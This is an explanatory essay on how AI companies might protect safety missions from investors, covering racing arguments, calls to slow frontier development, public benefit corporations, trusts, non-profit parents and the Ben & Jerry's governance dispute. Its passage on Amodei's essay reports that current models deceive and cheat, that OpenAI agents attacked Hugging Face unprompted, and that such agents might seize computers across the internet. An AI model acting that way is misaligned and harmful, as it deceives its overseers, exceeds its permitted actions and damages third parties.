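A careful AI company can reduce the risk of a disaster by setting an example for its rivals, but by competing with them it also leaves everyone less time to prepare. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 10% without the company, and its example leads rivals to adopt practices that cut the risk to 8%. If the lost time adds one percentage point, the risk is 9% and the company has made the world safer, but if it adds three, the risk is 11% and the company has done more harm than good.

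Nobody can measure these effects precisely, but we should doubt the argument if rivals copy the company's safeguards only on paper, or respond to each of its releases by bringing forward their own. We should also doubt it if the company keeps extending its lead when a smaller lead would give it nearly as much influence. Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't the leader, which weakens the case for being first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would discover this, and without one, outsiders can't tell what evidence would make it stop.

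### A mission above profit

OpenAI once made a much more demanding claim. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it warned investors that they would be wise to view their stake "in the spirit of a donation". It said that the new company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. A company that followed this rule would give up any profitable product that endangered its mission. It would not have to show that shareholders would gain later, so it could also justify safeguards that never pay for themselves.

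But few investors were making a donation. OpenAI let its first investors earn up to 100 times what they put in, so $10m could become $1bn. The warning required little sacrifice from OpenAI and protected it from complaints if investors lost their money. It also becomes harder to take seriously as the sums grow. A rich supporter might give away $10m, but the investors who put in $122bn in March 2026 expected a profit. A company that depends on such sums has to convince investors that they will profit, whatever priority its founding documents give to the mission.

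A company's mission can also become an argument for seeking profit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Someone who thinks OpenAI can ensure this only by building the technology first can defend almost anything that pays for more computing. Putting the mission above profit therefore protects the public only if the people who decide what the mission requires are not under pressure to raise that money.

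According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic doesn't claim that its mission always comes first, and directors who balance these interests may sometimes put profit first. newmoney reports that the founders also ask future shareholders not to treat buying the stock as merely an investment transaction, but shareholders aren't required to comply.

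### More time for safety research

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a delay is valuable if researchers use it well. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, and wants companies to use that time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

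Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

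His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get lasting, employee-like access to check a company's safety practices | Only the company; Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | Rival companies, and governments for some measures |
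| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify compliance | Foreign governments, above all China's |

Anthropic can't take the steps that would slow AI down unless others join it. Rivals that agreed to limit their progress could break competition law, which is probably one reason Amodei says some kinds of coordination need government support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the responses to the essay. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei welcomed the American government's later steps towards a hotline with China, which would be used to report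 AI incidents but wouldn't slow development.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the leading companies slow down equally, none loses ground to the others. His argument therefore gives a company a strong reason to join an agreement but a much weaker reason to slow down alone, when rivals may overtake it. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that it will go a little further than this argument requires, but six weeks is far short of the year or two he thinks the world needs.

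The value of a year's delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% today. If research halves it every year, two years of delay would cut it to 5%, and it would reach 1% in a little over four years. If research takes five years to halve it, two years of delay would cut it only to about 15%, and reaching 1% would take nearly 22 years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, is closer to the slower estimate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the world probably needs an international agreement.

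Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express reports that he would instead protect America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Both men value extra time, but if Lifland is right about how slow safety research is, Amodei's extra year or two would still leave a large risk.

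### Freedom from quarterly expectations

Founders can also argue that they will make better decisions if shareholders leave them alone. Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote in their 2004 letter to Google's future shareholders that outside pressures "too often tempt companies to sacrifice long term opportunities to meet quarterly market expectations". They declined to give ordinary earnings forecasts and kept control through shares with ten votes each. They also said they would fund a project with a 10% chance of earning $1bn. Such a project would earn $100m on average but fail nine times in ten, so a manager who must report steady profits may avoid it.

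The executives who told Graham and colleagues that they would turn down good projects to meet a forecast had this problem. But Page and Brin were promising to make more money for shareholders by being patient. In the same letter, they used the slogan "Don't be evil" and argued that a company that does good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the end. They did not promise to protect the public if doing so would leave shareholders permanently worse off.

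Freedom from shareholder control didn't keep Google out of trouble either. American regulators accused the company of deceiving users about privacy in 2011 and again in 2012, and the second case brought a then-record penalty of $22.5m, according to the Los Angeles Times. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. Its founders could outvote outside shareholders in those years, so it is hard to blame shareholder votes. Founders can also use their control to resist shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18bn over concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes.

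Anthropic's seven co-founders wrote a similar letter for their own listing in 2026. They devote more of it to AI itself than a typical company would devote to its product's dangers. Anthropic quotes their hope that AI could bring "cures for major diseases within reach" if people manage it well. Freedom Bunker reports that they name misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption as the main risks. On the share price, they pass on advice from several partners: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth" (The Irish Times, *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing*, 2026).

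This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to avoid short-term pressure. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005) that managers of an overvalued company can't meet investors' expectations by ordinary means, so they take risks or mislead people to keep the price up. Founders who control the votes face the same temptation if their employees' pay and their next share sale depend on the price. Anthropic then sold its shares for more than it had first proposed, which gives the founders higher expectations to meet, though it doesn't prove that the shares were overvalued.

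Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that their business model kept their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors gave it $1bn within three months and a further $2bn in 2025, at a reported valuation of $32bn. The claim was reasonable at first, because a company with no customers loses no sales when it delays.

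However, the company still needed staff and money. Meta tried to buy it in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Gross. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might drop the plan to release nothing until superintelligence was ready. He said that progress might take longer than expected, and that he had come to think it more important for the public to see powerful AI develop gradually. The second reason is a reasonable argument about safety. But investors who have waited years for a return would also welcome a product, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether commercial pressure had influenced him.

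### The case for profit and speed

Some critics think companies shouldn't make these sacrifices. The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, that a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is "spending someone else's money". In his view, the manager is in effect taxing shareholders and deciding how to spend the proceeds, without being elected to do either. Friedman thought companies should make as much money as they can within the law and without deception. Shareholders can then support whatever causes they like, and elected governments can deal with the harms.

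This objection has some force at Anthropic, where the co-founders will control 50.1% of the general votes through a share that has no economic rights. If they delay a model, most of the money they give up belongs to other people. But Friedman allowed that people can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a school. Anthropic told investors about its purpose before it sold them shares, so those who chose to buy have little reason to complain that they weren't told. People who save through index funds have a more reasonable complaint, because those funds had to buy the stock whatever their customers thought of the mission.

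Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reply more generally in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They point out that Friedman's argument works well if shareholders can do the same good with their dividends as the company could have done with its profits. This is true of a gift to an art museum, but often not of preventing a harm the company itself causes. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the shareholders can't undo the damage with a donation. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such choices, which fits poorly with Anthropic's share structure.

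Other critics think faster progress is the greatest benefit a company can give the public. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. Amodei also takes this argument seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. An industry-wide delay could lead to many more deaths like his.

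The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, sets out the argument for developing superintelligence quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who are alive today, all of whom will eventually die without a great medical advance. In his simplest calculation, a person has 40 years left but could expect to live about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Developing superintelligence therefore increases that person's expected years of life unless the chance of disaster is above about 97%. When he also assumes that safety research makes the technology less dangerous over time, he often finds it best to develop it quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

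The case for speed depends heavily on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted the enormous number of people who might live in the future and calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The case for speed is also weaker if AI cures diseases without extending life by centuries, because people would then gain much less if the gamble succeeded. But Andreessen and others can fairly ask for evidence that a particular delay reduces the risk, since a delay in which researchers learn nothing useful lets people die without saving anyone.

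Zuckerberg has taken a more moderate position. Shortly after Amodei's essay in September 2026, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If each company holds back the models that need more work, the public can keep using the ones that are ready. This approach also avoids a deal among the largest developers, who could use common limits to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

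A company's willingness to wait may depend on how close its rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, even though it understands the danger perfectly. Meta's delay is evidence that a company can hold back one model without an agreement, but weaker evidence that a company would wait as long as safety required while its rivals took its customers.

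### What Anthropic told its investors

In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic listed among its main advantages a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", The Straits Times reports. But it also warned that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Unlike Google's founders, who had asked shareholders to be patient in return for a larger gain, Anthropic warned investors that there might be no such gain.

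The two statements can both be true, because safety may be profitable in general and still lose money in particular cases. But the warning is not a promise. Companies have a strong legal reason to mention anything that might hurt their shareholders, since investors can sue over hidden risks. About 80 of the draft's 261 pages described risks. The main practical effect of such a warning is that if Anthropic later accepts a large loss for the public's sake, its directors can remind angry shareholders that the company told them this might happen.

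Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic used the prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. Anthropic does describe its approach as "different" from that of "a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). But a company selling shares has an obvious reason not to dwell on how much profit it might give up.

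Some evidence counts against his reading. Anthropic told investors that it had lost revenue because of its ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it disclosed a training delay of more than a month. A company that wanted to seem entirely ordinary would have played down these specific sacrifices too. However, Anthropic had already accepted them, so investors could learn that it sometimes gives up money for its principles but had little basis for estimating how much it would give up next time.

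## Which legal structures can protect a mission from investors?

A founder's personal commitment to the public good doesn't bind whoever runs the company next. Founders who want the mission to outlast them can write it into the company's legal structure. Legal structures differ in who holds power over the company, who can go to court if it neglects its mission, and who can undo the structure.

### Public benefit corporations

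Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC differs from an ordinary corporation mainly in what its directors must consider. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its founding certificate.

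The section doesn't specify how much weight each of these interests should get. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board can sell a product that earns $500m or a safer version that earns $300m. It could choose the safer version because the public's safety is worth the lost $200m, or the riskier one because $200m would pay for a lot of research. A court would probably accept either choice from directors who had studied the question, so PBC law permits them to favour the mission but doesn't require it.

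The permission is still useful, because an ordinary board would have to justify the lost $200m by arguing that shareholders would eventually gain from it. This matters most when the company is for sale. Delaware courts generally expect an ordinary board that sells control for cash to seek the best price, while a PBC's board can probably accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

Section 366 requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. But the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require this.

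Members of the public can't sue a PBC for neglecting its mission. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product can still sue for negligence. Only shareholders can ask a court to enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires them to own together at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less.

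Listing therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic over its mission. Before, shareholders needed 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $19bn when private investors valued the company at $965bn in May 2026. Now a group of shareholders needs only $2m of stock, which a small pension fund could own. Shareholders who think the board cares too much about the public can sue too. But plaintiffs would have trouble winning anything. Delaware companies usually exempt their directors from paying damages for mistakes made in good faith, and directors without a conflict of interest don't act in bad faith merely by balancing the interests of shareholders and the public badly, unless the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise.

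Shareholders can also vote to end a company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Until 2020, a section of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required two-thirds of the votes for a PBC to become an ordinary corporation. The legislature has since removed that section. The change now takes an ordinary amendment to the certificate of incorporation, proposed by the board and approved by a majority of the voting shares. Shareholders can't start this process themselves, but they can elect directors who will. A company that wants more protection can write a higher threshold into its certificate.

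### How xAI gave up the status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, chose Nevada's version of the form, the benefit corporation. According to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from Nevada's business register, the company dates from 9 March 2023. Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in several ways, as a comparison with the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter shows:

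| | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' task | Balance three interests | Consider seven listed factors, with no set priority unless the company states one |
| Report | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on any company website |
| Measure of success | The board's own standards | An outside body's standard, but with no required audit |
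| Who may sue over the mission | Shareholders with 2% of the shares, or $2m of shares if the company is listed | The company, any director, a holder of 2% of a class of shares, a 5% owner of a parent company, or anyone the company's articles name |
| Vote to end the status | A majority of the voting shares | Two-thirds of every class of shares |

Nevada law has xAI's own board prepare the yearly report on the company's compliance, and only requires the board to use a standard that an independent body developed. The Decoder reported incorrectly that an outsider had to assess compliance. Nevada also rules out money damages when a company fails to create the public benefit it promised.

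xAI ended its public benefit status in May 2024, about fourteen months after it was formed, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on Nevada records and CNBC's reporting. It could have owed at most one yearly report in that time. The change drew so little notice that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation a year later.

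xAI doesn't appear to have explained the decision publicly. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, cite a news report from the same month that xAI had raised $6bn. New investors may have wanted a simpler company, but nobody has shown that they asked for the change. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for leaving its non-profit origins behind. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in court in 2026, he agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI shared it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

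Nevada's two-thirds rule didn't preserve xAI's status as a benefit corporation because the rule protects a mission only when enough shareholders want to keep it. The rule would have been more useful if a charity had held a separate class of xAI's shares. Every class must approve dropping the status, even a class that normally has no vote, so the charity could have blocked the change with a tiny stake in the company.

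### Supervoting shares

Founders can keep investors from outvoting them by holding supervoting shares, which carry far more votes per share than ordinary stock. If founders own a fraction *f* of the company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founders hold 10*f*/(10*f* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. Founders with 10% of the company then have about 53% of the votes. They lose their majority when their stake falls below one-eleventh, or about 9%.

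Companies that need a lot of outside money can reach that point quickly, because every new share they sell makes the founders' stake smaller. Google began issuing shares with no votes in 2014 so it could pay staff and buy companies without weakening Larry Page and Sergey Brin's control.

These shares protect whatever the founders want, which may or may not be the mission. Mark Zuckerberg used his votes at Meta to keep investing in virtual reality, a product he believes in, while the division responsible lost more than $60bn. Many chief executives would have been fired for losing that much. Outside shareholders would have been just as unable to stop him if he had spent the money on preventing harm or refused to spend anything on it.

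Nobody can sue founders for voting against a mission that exists only in their letters to shareholders. Courts stop controlling shareholders from enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense, but this protects investors rather than the public. The founders' control usually ends when they die, or when they sell or give up their special shares, and some companies also set an expiry date. Founders can also sell the company, including its mission. Ben & Jerry's had special shares but still became part of Unilever in 2000.

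### Non-profit parents

The directors of a non-profit parent owe their duty to its purpose, and they can choose the business's directors and replace any who neglect that purpose. Investors can own most of the business's economic value without being able to outvote the parent. The non-profit's directors usually choose their own successors, so investors can't gradually take over its board either.

A charity has no owners to complain when its directors neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general supervise it on the public's behalf. They can demand documents, sue directors and oppose a transfer of the charity's assets. Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI, because it is a Delaware non-profit with its headquarters in California. Fortune reports that former employees and other charities asked both to block OpenAI's plan to restructure. In October 2025, after what she described as a long and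 intensive negotiation, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that OpenAI had agreed to a governance structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", according to Delaware News (2025). She said that she and California's attorney general had a continuing duty to hold OpenAI accountable.

This is stronger public enforcement than a PBC faces, but it depends on officials whom the public can petition but not compel to act. Both attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties. They may not want to ruin a large employer, and they can settle for less than critics asked. Other people usually have little standing to enforce a charity's purpose. Musk tried to do so as a former donor to OpenAI, and the company replied that he wanted to "usurp" the attorneys general's authority (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit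 transition*). A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Non-profit control is also harder to undo than PBC status. A charity can sell a business or give up some of its power over one, but it has to get fair value in return and use the proceeds for its charitable purpose. Delaware forbids a non-profit to merge with a PBC, which blocks one easy way of turning a charity's assets into shareholders' property. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried to curb its non-profit directors' power in 2025 and found this difficult because of its origins as a non-profit.

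Few founders can copy this structure once they have ordinary investors, because those investors would have to hand control to a charity. Founders can set the terms before any investor arrives if they start with a non-profit, as OpenAI's founders did, or give their company to a foundation, as some European industrialists did.

### Purpose trusts

In a trust, trustees hold property for someone else's benefit. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandchildren, they can sue the trustees for misusing it. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold property to advance a goal, so there are no such beneficiaries. Courts traditionally refused to uphold most non-charitable purpose trusts because nobody could enforce them. Delaware allows them by statute, and the founder can specify in the trust document who may enforce the trust.

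A trust can influence a company without owning much of it. The company creates a special class of shares with almost no claim on its profits but the right to elect some of its directors, then gives those shares to the trustees. If the trustees elect three of five directors, they choose a majority of the board, even though investors own nearly all of the company's economic value. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way. Its Class T shares originally let the trustees elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three over time.

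Trustees who elect directors can't give them orders, though. The directors owe their duties to the company, and at a PBC they, like any other director, must balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Trustees who think the board has got the balance wrong can replace directors at the next election, or sooner if the company's governing documents let them remove directors.

Outsiders have less power over a purpose trust than over a charity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as its lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders may enforce it, but the public may not. An attorney general would probably have no supervisory role either, because the trust's purpose includes the company's pursuit of profit and so isn't purely charitable. Most of those with the right to enforce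 the mission would therefore lose money if the trustees took it very seriously.

The founding document also determines how the trust can end. It can require the trustees' consent to any change, or it can include an investor failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders remove the trustees or their powers without their consent. Anthropic's trust has a failsafe.

Mission guardians are trustees or non-profit directors who can put the mission above investors' returns. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals" because nobody can dismiss them for doing the job badly. Investors can tie a manager's pay to profit, but there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity for setting a guardian's pay. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to investors, but Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also intervene too much and harm both the investors and the mission. Fried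 and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. That seems likely for companies that already have investors to persuade. However, a failsafe that lets investors remove guardians weakens the guardians most when investors have the most money at stake.

### The windfall clause

A company can also make a commitment about its profits without changing who controls it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. The proposal measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and applies higher rates to higher bands of profit, much as an income tax does.

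Suppose gross world product is $100 trillion and a company signs a clause with these invented rates:

| Yearly profit | Share the company gives away | What it owes on a profit of $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The first $100bn | Nothing | Nothing |
| From $100bn to $1 trillion | 1% | $9bn |
| Above $1 trillion | 20% | $400bn |

A company that earned $3 trillion in a year would owe $409bn, or about 14% of its profit. One that earned $150bn would owe only $500m. If the signing company thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever earning $3 trillion in a year, its expected cost for that year is about $409m. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can justify such a promise to shareholders because it earns goodwill from governments, employees and the public while a payment is still unlikely.

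Like a safety pledge, the clause is time-inconsistent, because the company will already have benefited from the goodwill by the time it owes the $409bn. American courts generally don't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the clause would have to be a contract with someone who could sue, such as a charity set up to distribute the money. The company could still lower its profits by spending more on computing power, or sell its best technology to a business that hadn't signed the clause. A company that earns 3% of the world's output might also have more influence over governments than the charity suing it.

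A windfall clause also does little to make AI safer. It would give the public a share of the gains from a successful product, but most of each extra dollar would still go to shareholders, so directors would still have a strong reason to sell it.

### One decision under each structure

Suppose a company sells an AI model that earns $3bn a year. Its researchers estimate a 2% chance each year that criminals will use the model to do $500bn of damage to other people. The expected harm is $10bn a year, so cancelling the model would make the public better off and shareholders worse off. The table shows who could overrule the company's board to cancel the model, and who could overrule it to keep selling the model.

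| Structure | If the board cancels, who can bring the model back? | If the board keeps the model, who can have it withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, by electing new directors | Shareholders, by electing new directors |
| PBC | The same shareholders | The same shareholders; large enough holders can also sue, with little chance of success |
| Supervoting shares | The founders | The founders |
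| Non-profit parent | The non-profit's board | The non-profit's board; an attorney general can put pressure on it |
| Purpose trust that elects most directors | The trustees, or enough shareholders to use a failsafe | The trustees, by choosing new directors |
| Windfall clause | Whoever could have done so without the clause | Whoever could have done so without the clause |

Shareholders who want to reverse the cancellation may have to wait until the next board election to replace the directors. If the election is nine months away, the cancellation will cost the company about $2.25bn by then. In the meantime, the directors can explain their decision, and an attacker who would have used the model has to find another model. Even an ordinary board can therefore protect the public for a while if its members are willing to lose their seats.

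Only a non-profit parent gives a public official much say in the decision. An attorney general can act when a charity's directors ignore its purpose, but is unlikely to win a dispute over whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 0.2%. These structures mostly move the decision from investors to founders, directors or trustees, and the public has to rely on their judgement.

Companies can combine these structures. OpenAI's business is now a PBC under a non-profit, and Anthropic is a PBC with both a trust and founders who hold special voting power. This helps if each structure covers a gap in another. For example, a trust can appoint directors who care about the mission, and PBC status makes it legally safer for those directors to pursue it. But if founders have enough votes to replace the trust's directors or abolish the trust, protection of the mission depends on the founders, even if the company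 has other safeguards.

Investors and employees also have power that doesn't appear in the table. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fan and Nguyen. A board that cancels a $3bn product could face a similar revolt.

Rivals can also undo much of the good. Fried and Reiter argue that companies without guardians will rush to take any profitable opportunity a guarded company gives up. If one does so after a month, the public avoids only about $800m of expected harm, while the cautious company's shareholders keep losing $3bn a year. Better internal governance at one company is therefore most useful when rivals can't soon copy its product.

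### A compulsory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen think the structures AI companies have invented for themselves work badly. They point to the safety researchers who left OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling very powerful AI until they resigned in May 2024. They would instead amend state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee on its board.

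Fan and Nguyen's proposed committee would consist of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would keep up with the risks and benefits of the company's technology, draw up a compliance framework for the full board to adopt, and require regular audits. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They admit that the committee would cost young companies money they would rather spend on their models, but consider the danger serious enough to justify the expense.

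A committee like this would mean at least three directors understood the technology, which no structure in the table guarantees. It could also make warnings harder to ignore. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors of an AI company who received a written warning about a dangerous model and did nothing would find it hard to claim they hadn't known.

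But the committee in Fan and Nguyen's proposal can only review and recommend. With the $3bn model, it could advise the board to cancel, but the other directors could outvote it. Investors or founders would still elect its members, so a member who opposed too many profitable products might lose their seat. Members could also have conflicts of interest, since many people with the right expertise work for AI companies or hope to. Legislators could make the committee much stronger by letting it block a release and having someone other than investors appoint it, but that would raise the same worries about unaccountable guardians.

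The comparison with audit committees also offers only limited reassurance. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had an audit committee led by a distinguished accounting professor. Congress responded in 2002 by giving such committees direct authority over outside auditors, who follow detailed accounting standards. AI safety has no comparable standards yet, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same model was safe to sell.

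State law may also be the wrong place to require a safety committee. American companies can choose which state's corporate law governs them, wherever they operate. If Delaware required a safety committee and Nevada didn't, the companies least interested in safety would have the most reason to reincorporate in Nevada. A federal law or a stock exchange's listing rules would be harder to avoid, although listing rules wouldn't apply to a company like OpenAI while it remained private.

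## What do older mission-led companies show?

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their present structures only a few years ago, too recently to tell how such arrangements change over time. Some older companies have had comparable arrangements for decades. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, gave a self-appointed board power over its social mission in 2000, and charitable foundations have controlled a few large companies for much longer.

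### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and sold shares to the public in 1984. They paid a living wage, opposed the use of growth hormones in cows, and kept control through special shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business. Fried and Reiter give a detailed history of what followed. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He doesn't say which side hired him, so his conclusions are worth checking against the documents he cites.

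To close the deal, Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep its own board of eleven directors. Unilever chose two of them. The other nine were independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and they could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably thought would damage it. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. Both sides could therefore claim authority over decisions such as whether to renew a licence.

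The arrangement ran for two decades without open conflict. The directors say it saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the plant, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept it open.

The serious trouble began over Israel, where a businessman called Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in the settlements, but Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because selling in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory was inconsistent with its values. The chief executive also promised that the brand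 would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors hadn't agreed to this and publicly accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel. At least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111m of its shares. Zinger sued as well. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by permanently giving him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the settlements, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. The directors, who had tried to end his sales in the settlements, could no longer stop them.

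In their court filings, the directors blame Unilever for this outcome. They say the acquisition agreement made them responsible for protecting the brand, and that Unilever gave part of it away without their consent. They also say that when they objected, Unilever withheld their pay and money meant for charities. Unilever settled their first lawsuit in December 2022, promising $5m to human rights and humanitarian groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later set the amount at $2m a year for at least ten years.

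The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked the donations, failed to pay the almond farmers, stopped four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims. An arbitrator had ruled in March 2024 that Unilever acted reasonably when it rejected the first two groups Mittal chose.

Fried and Reiter think the directors went beyond their mandate. Under the company's founding documents, its mission is "nonpartisan" and any new objectives must be consistent with its historical ones, which Fried and Reiter say concerned matters like sustainability, philanthropy and farming. But the same mission statement, which they quote in a footnote, commits the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". A director could plausibly think this covered the West Bank, so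 the wording Unilever had agreed to was loose enough to support both readings.

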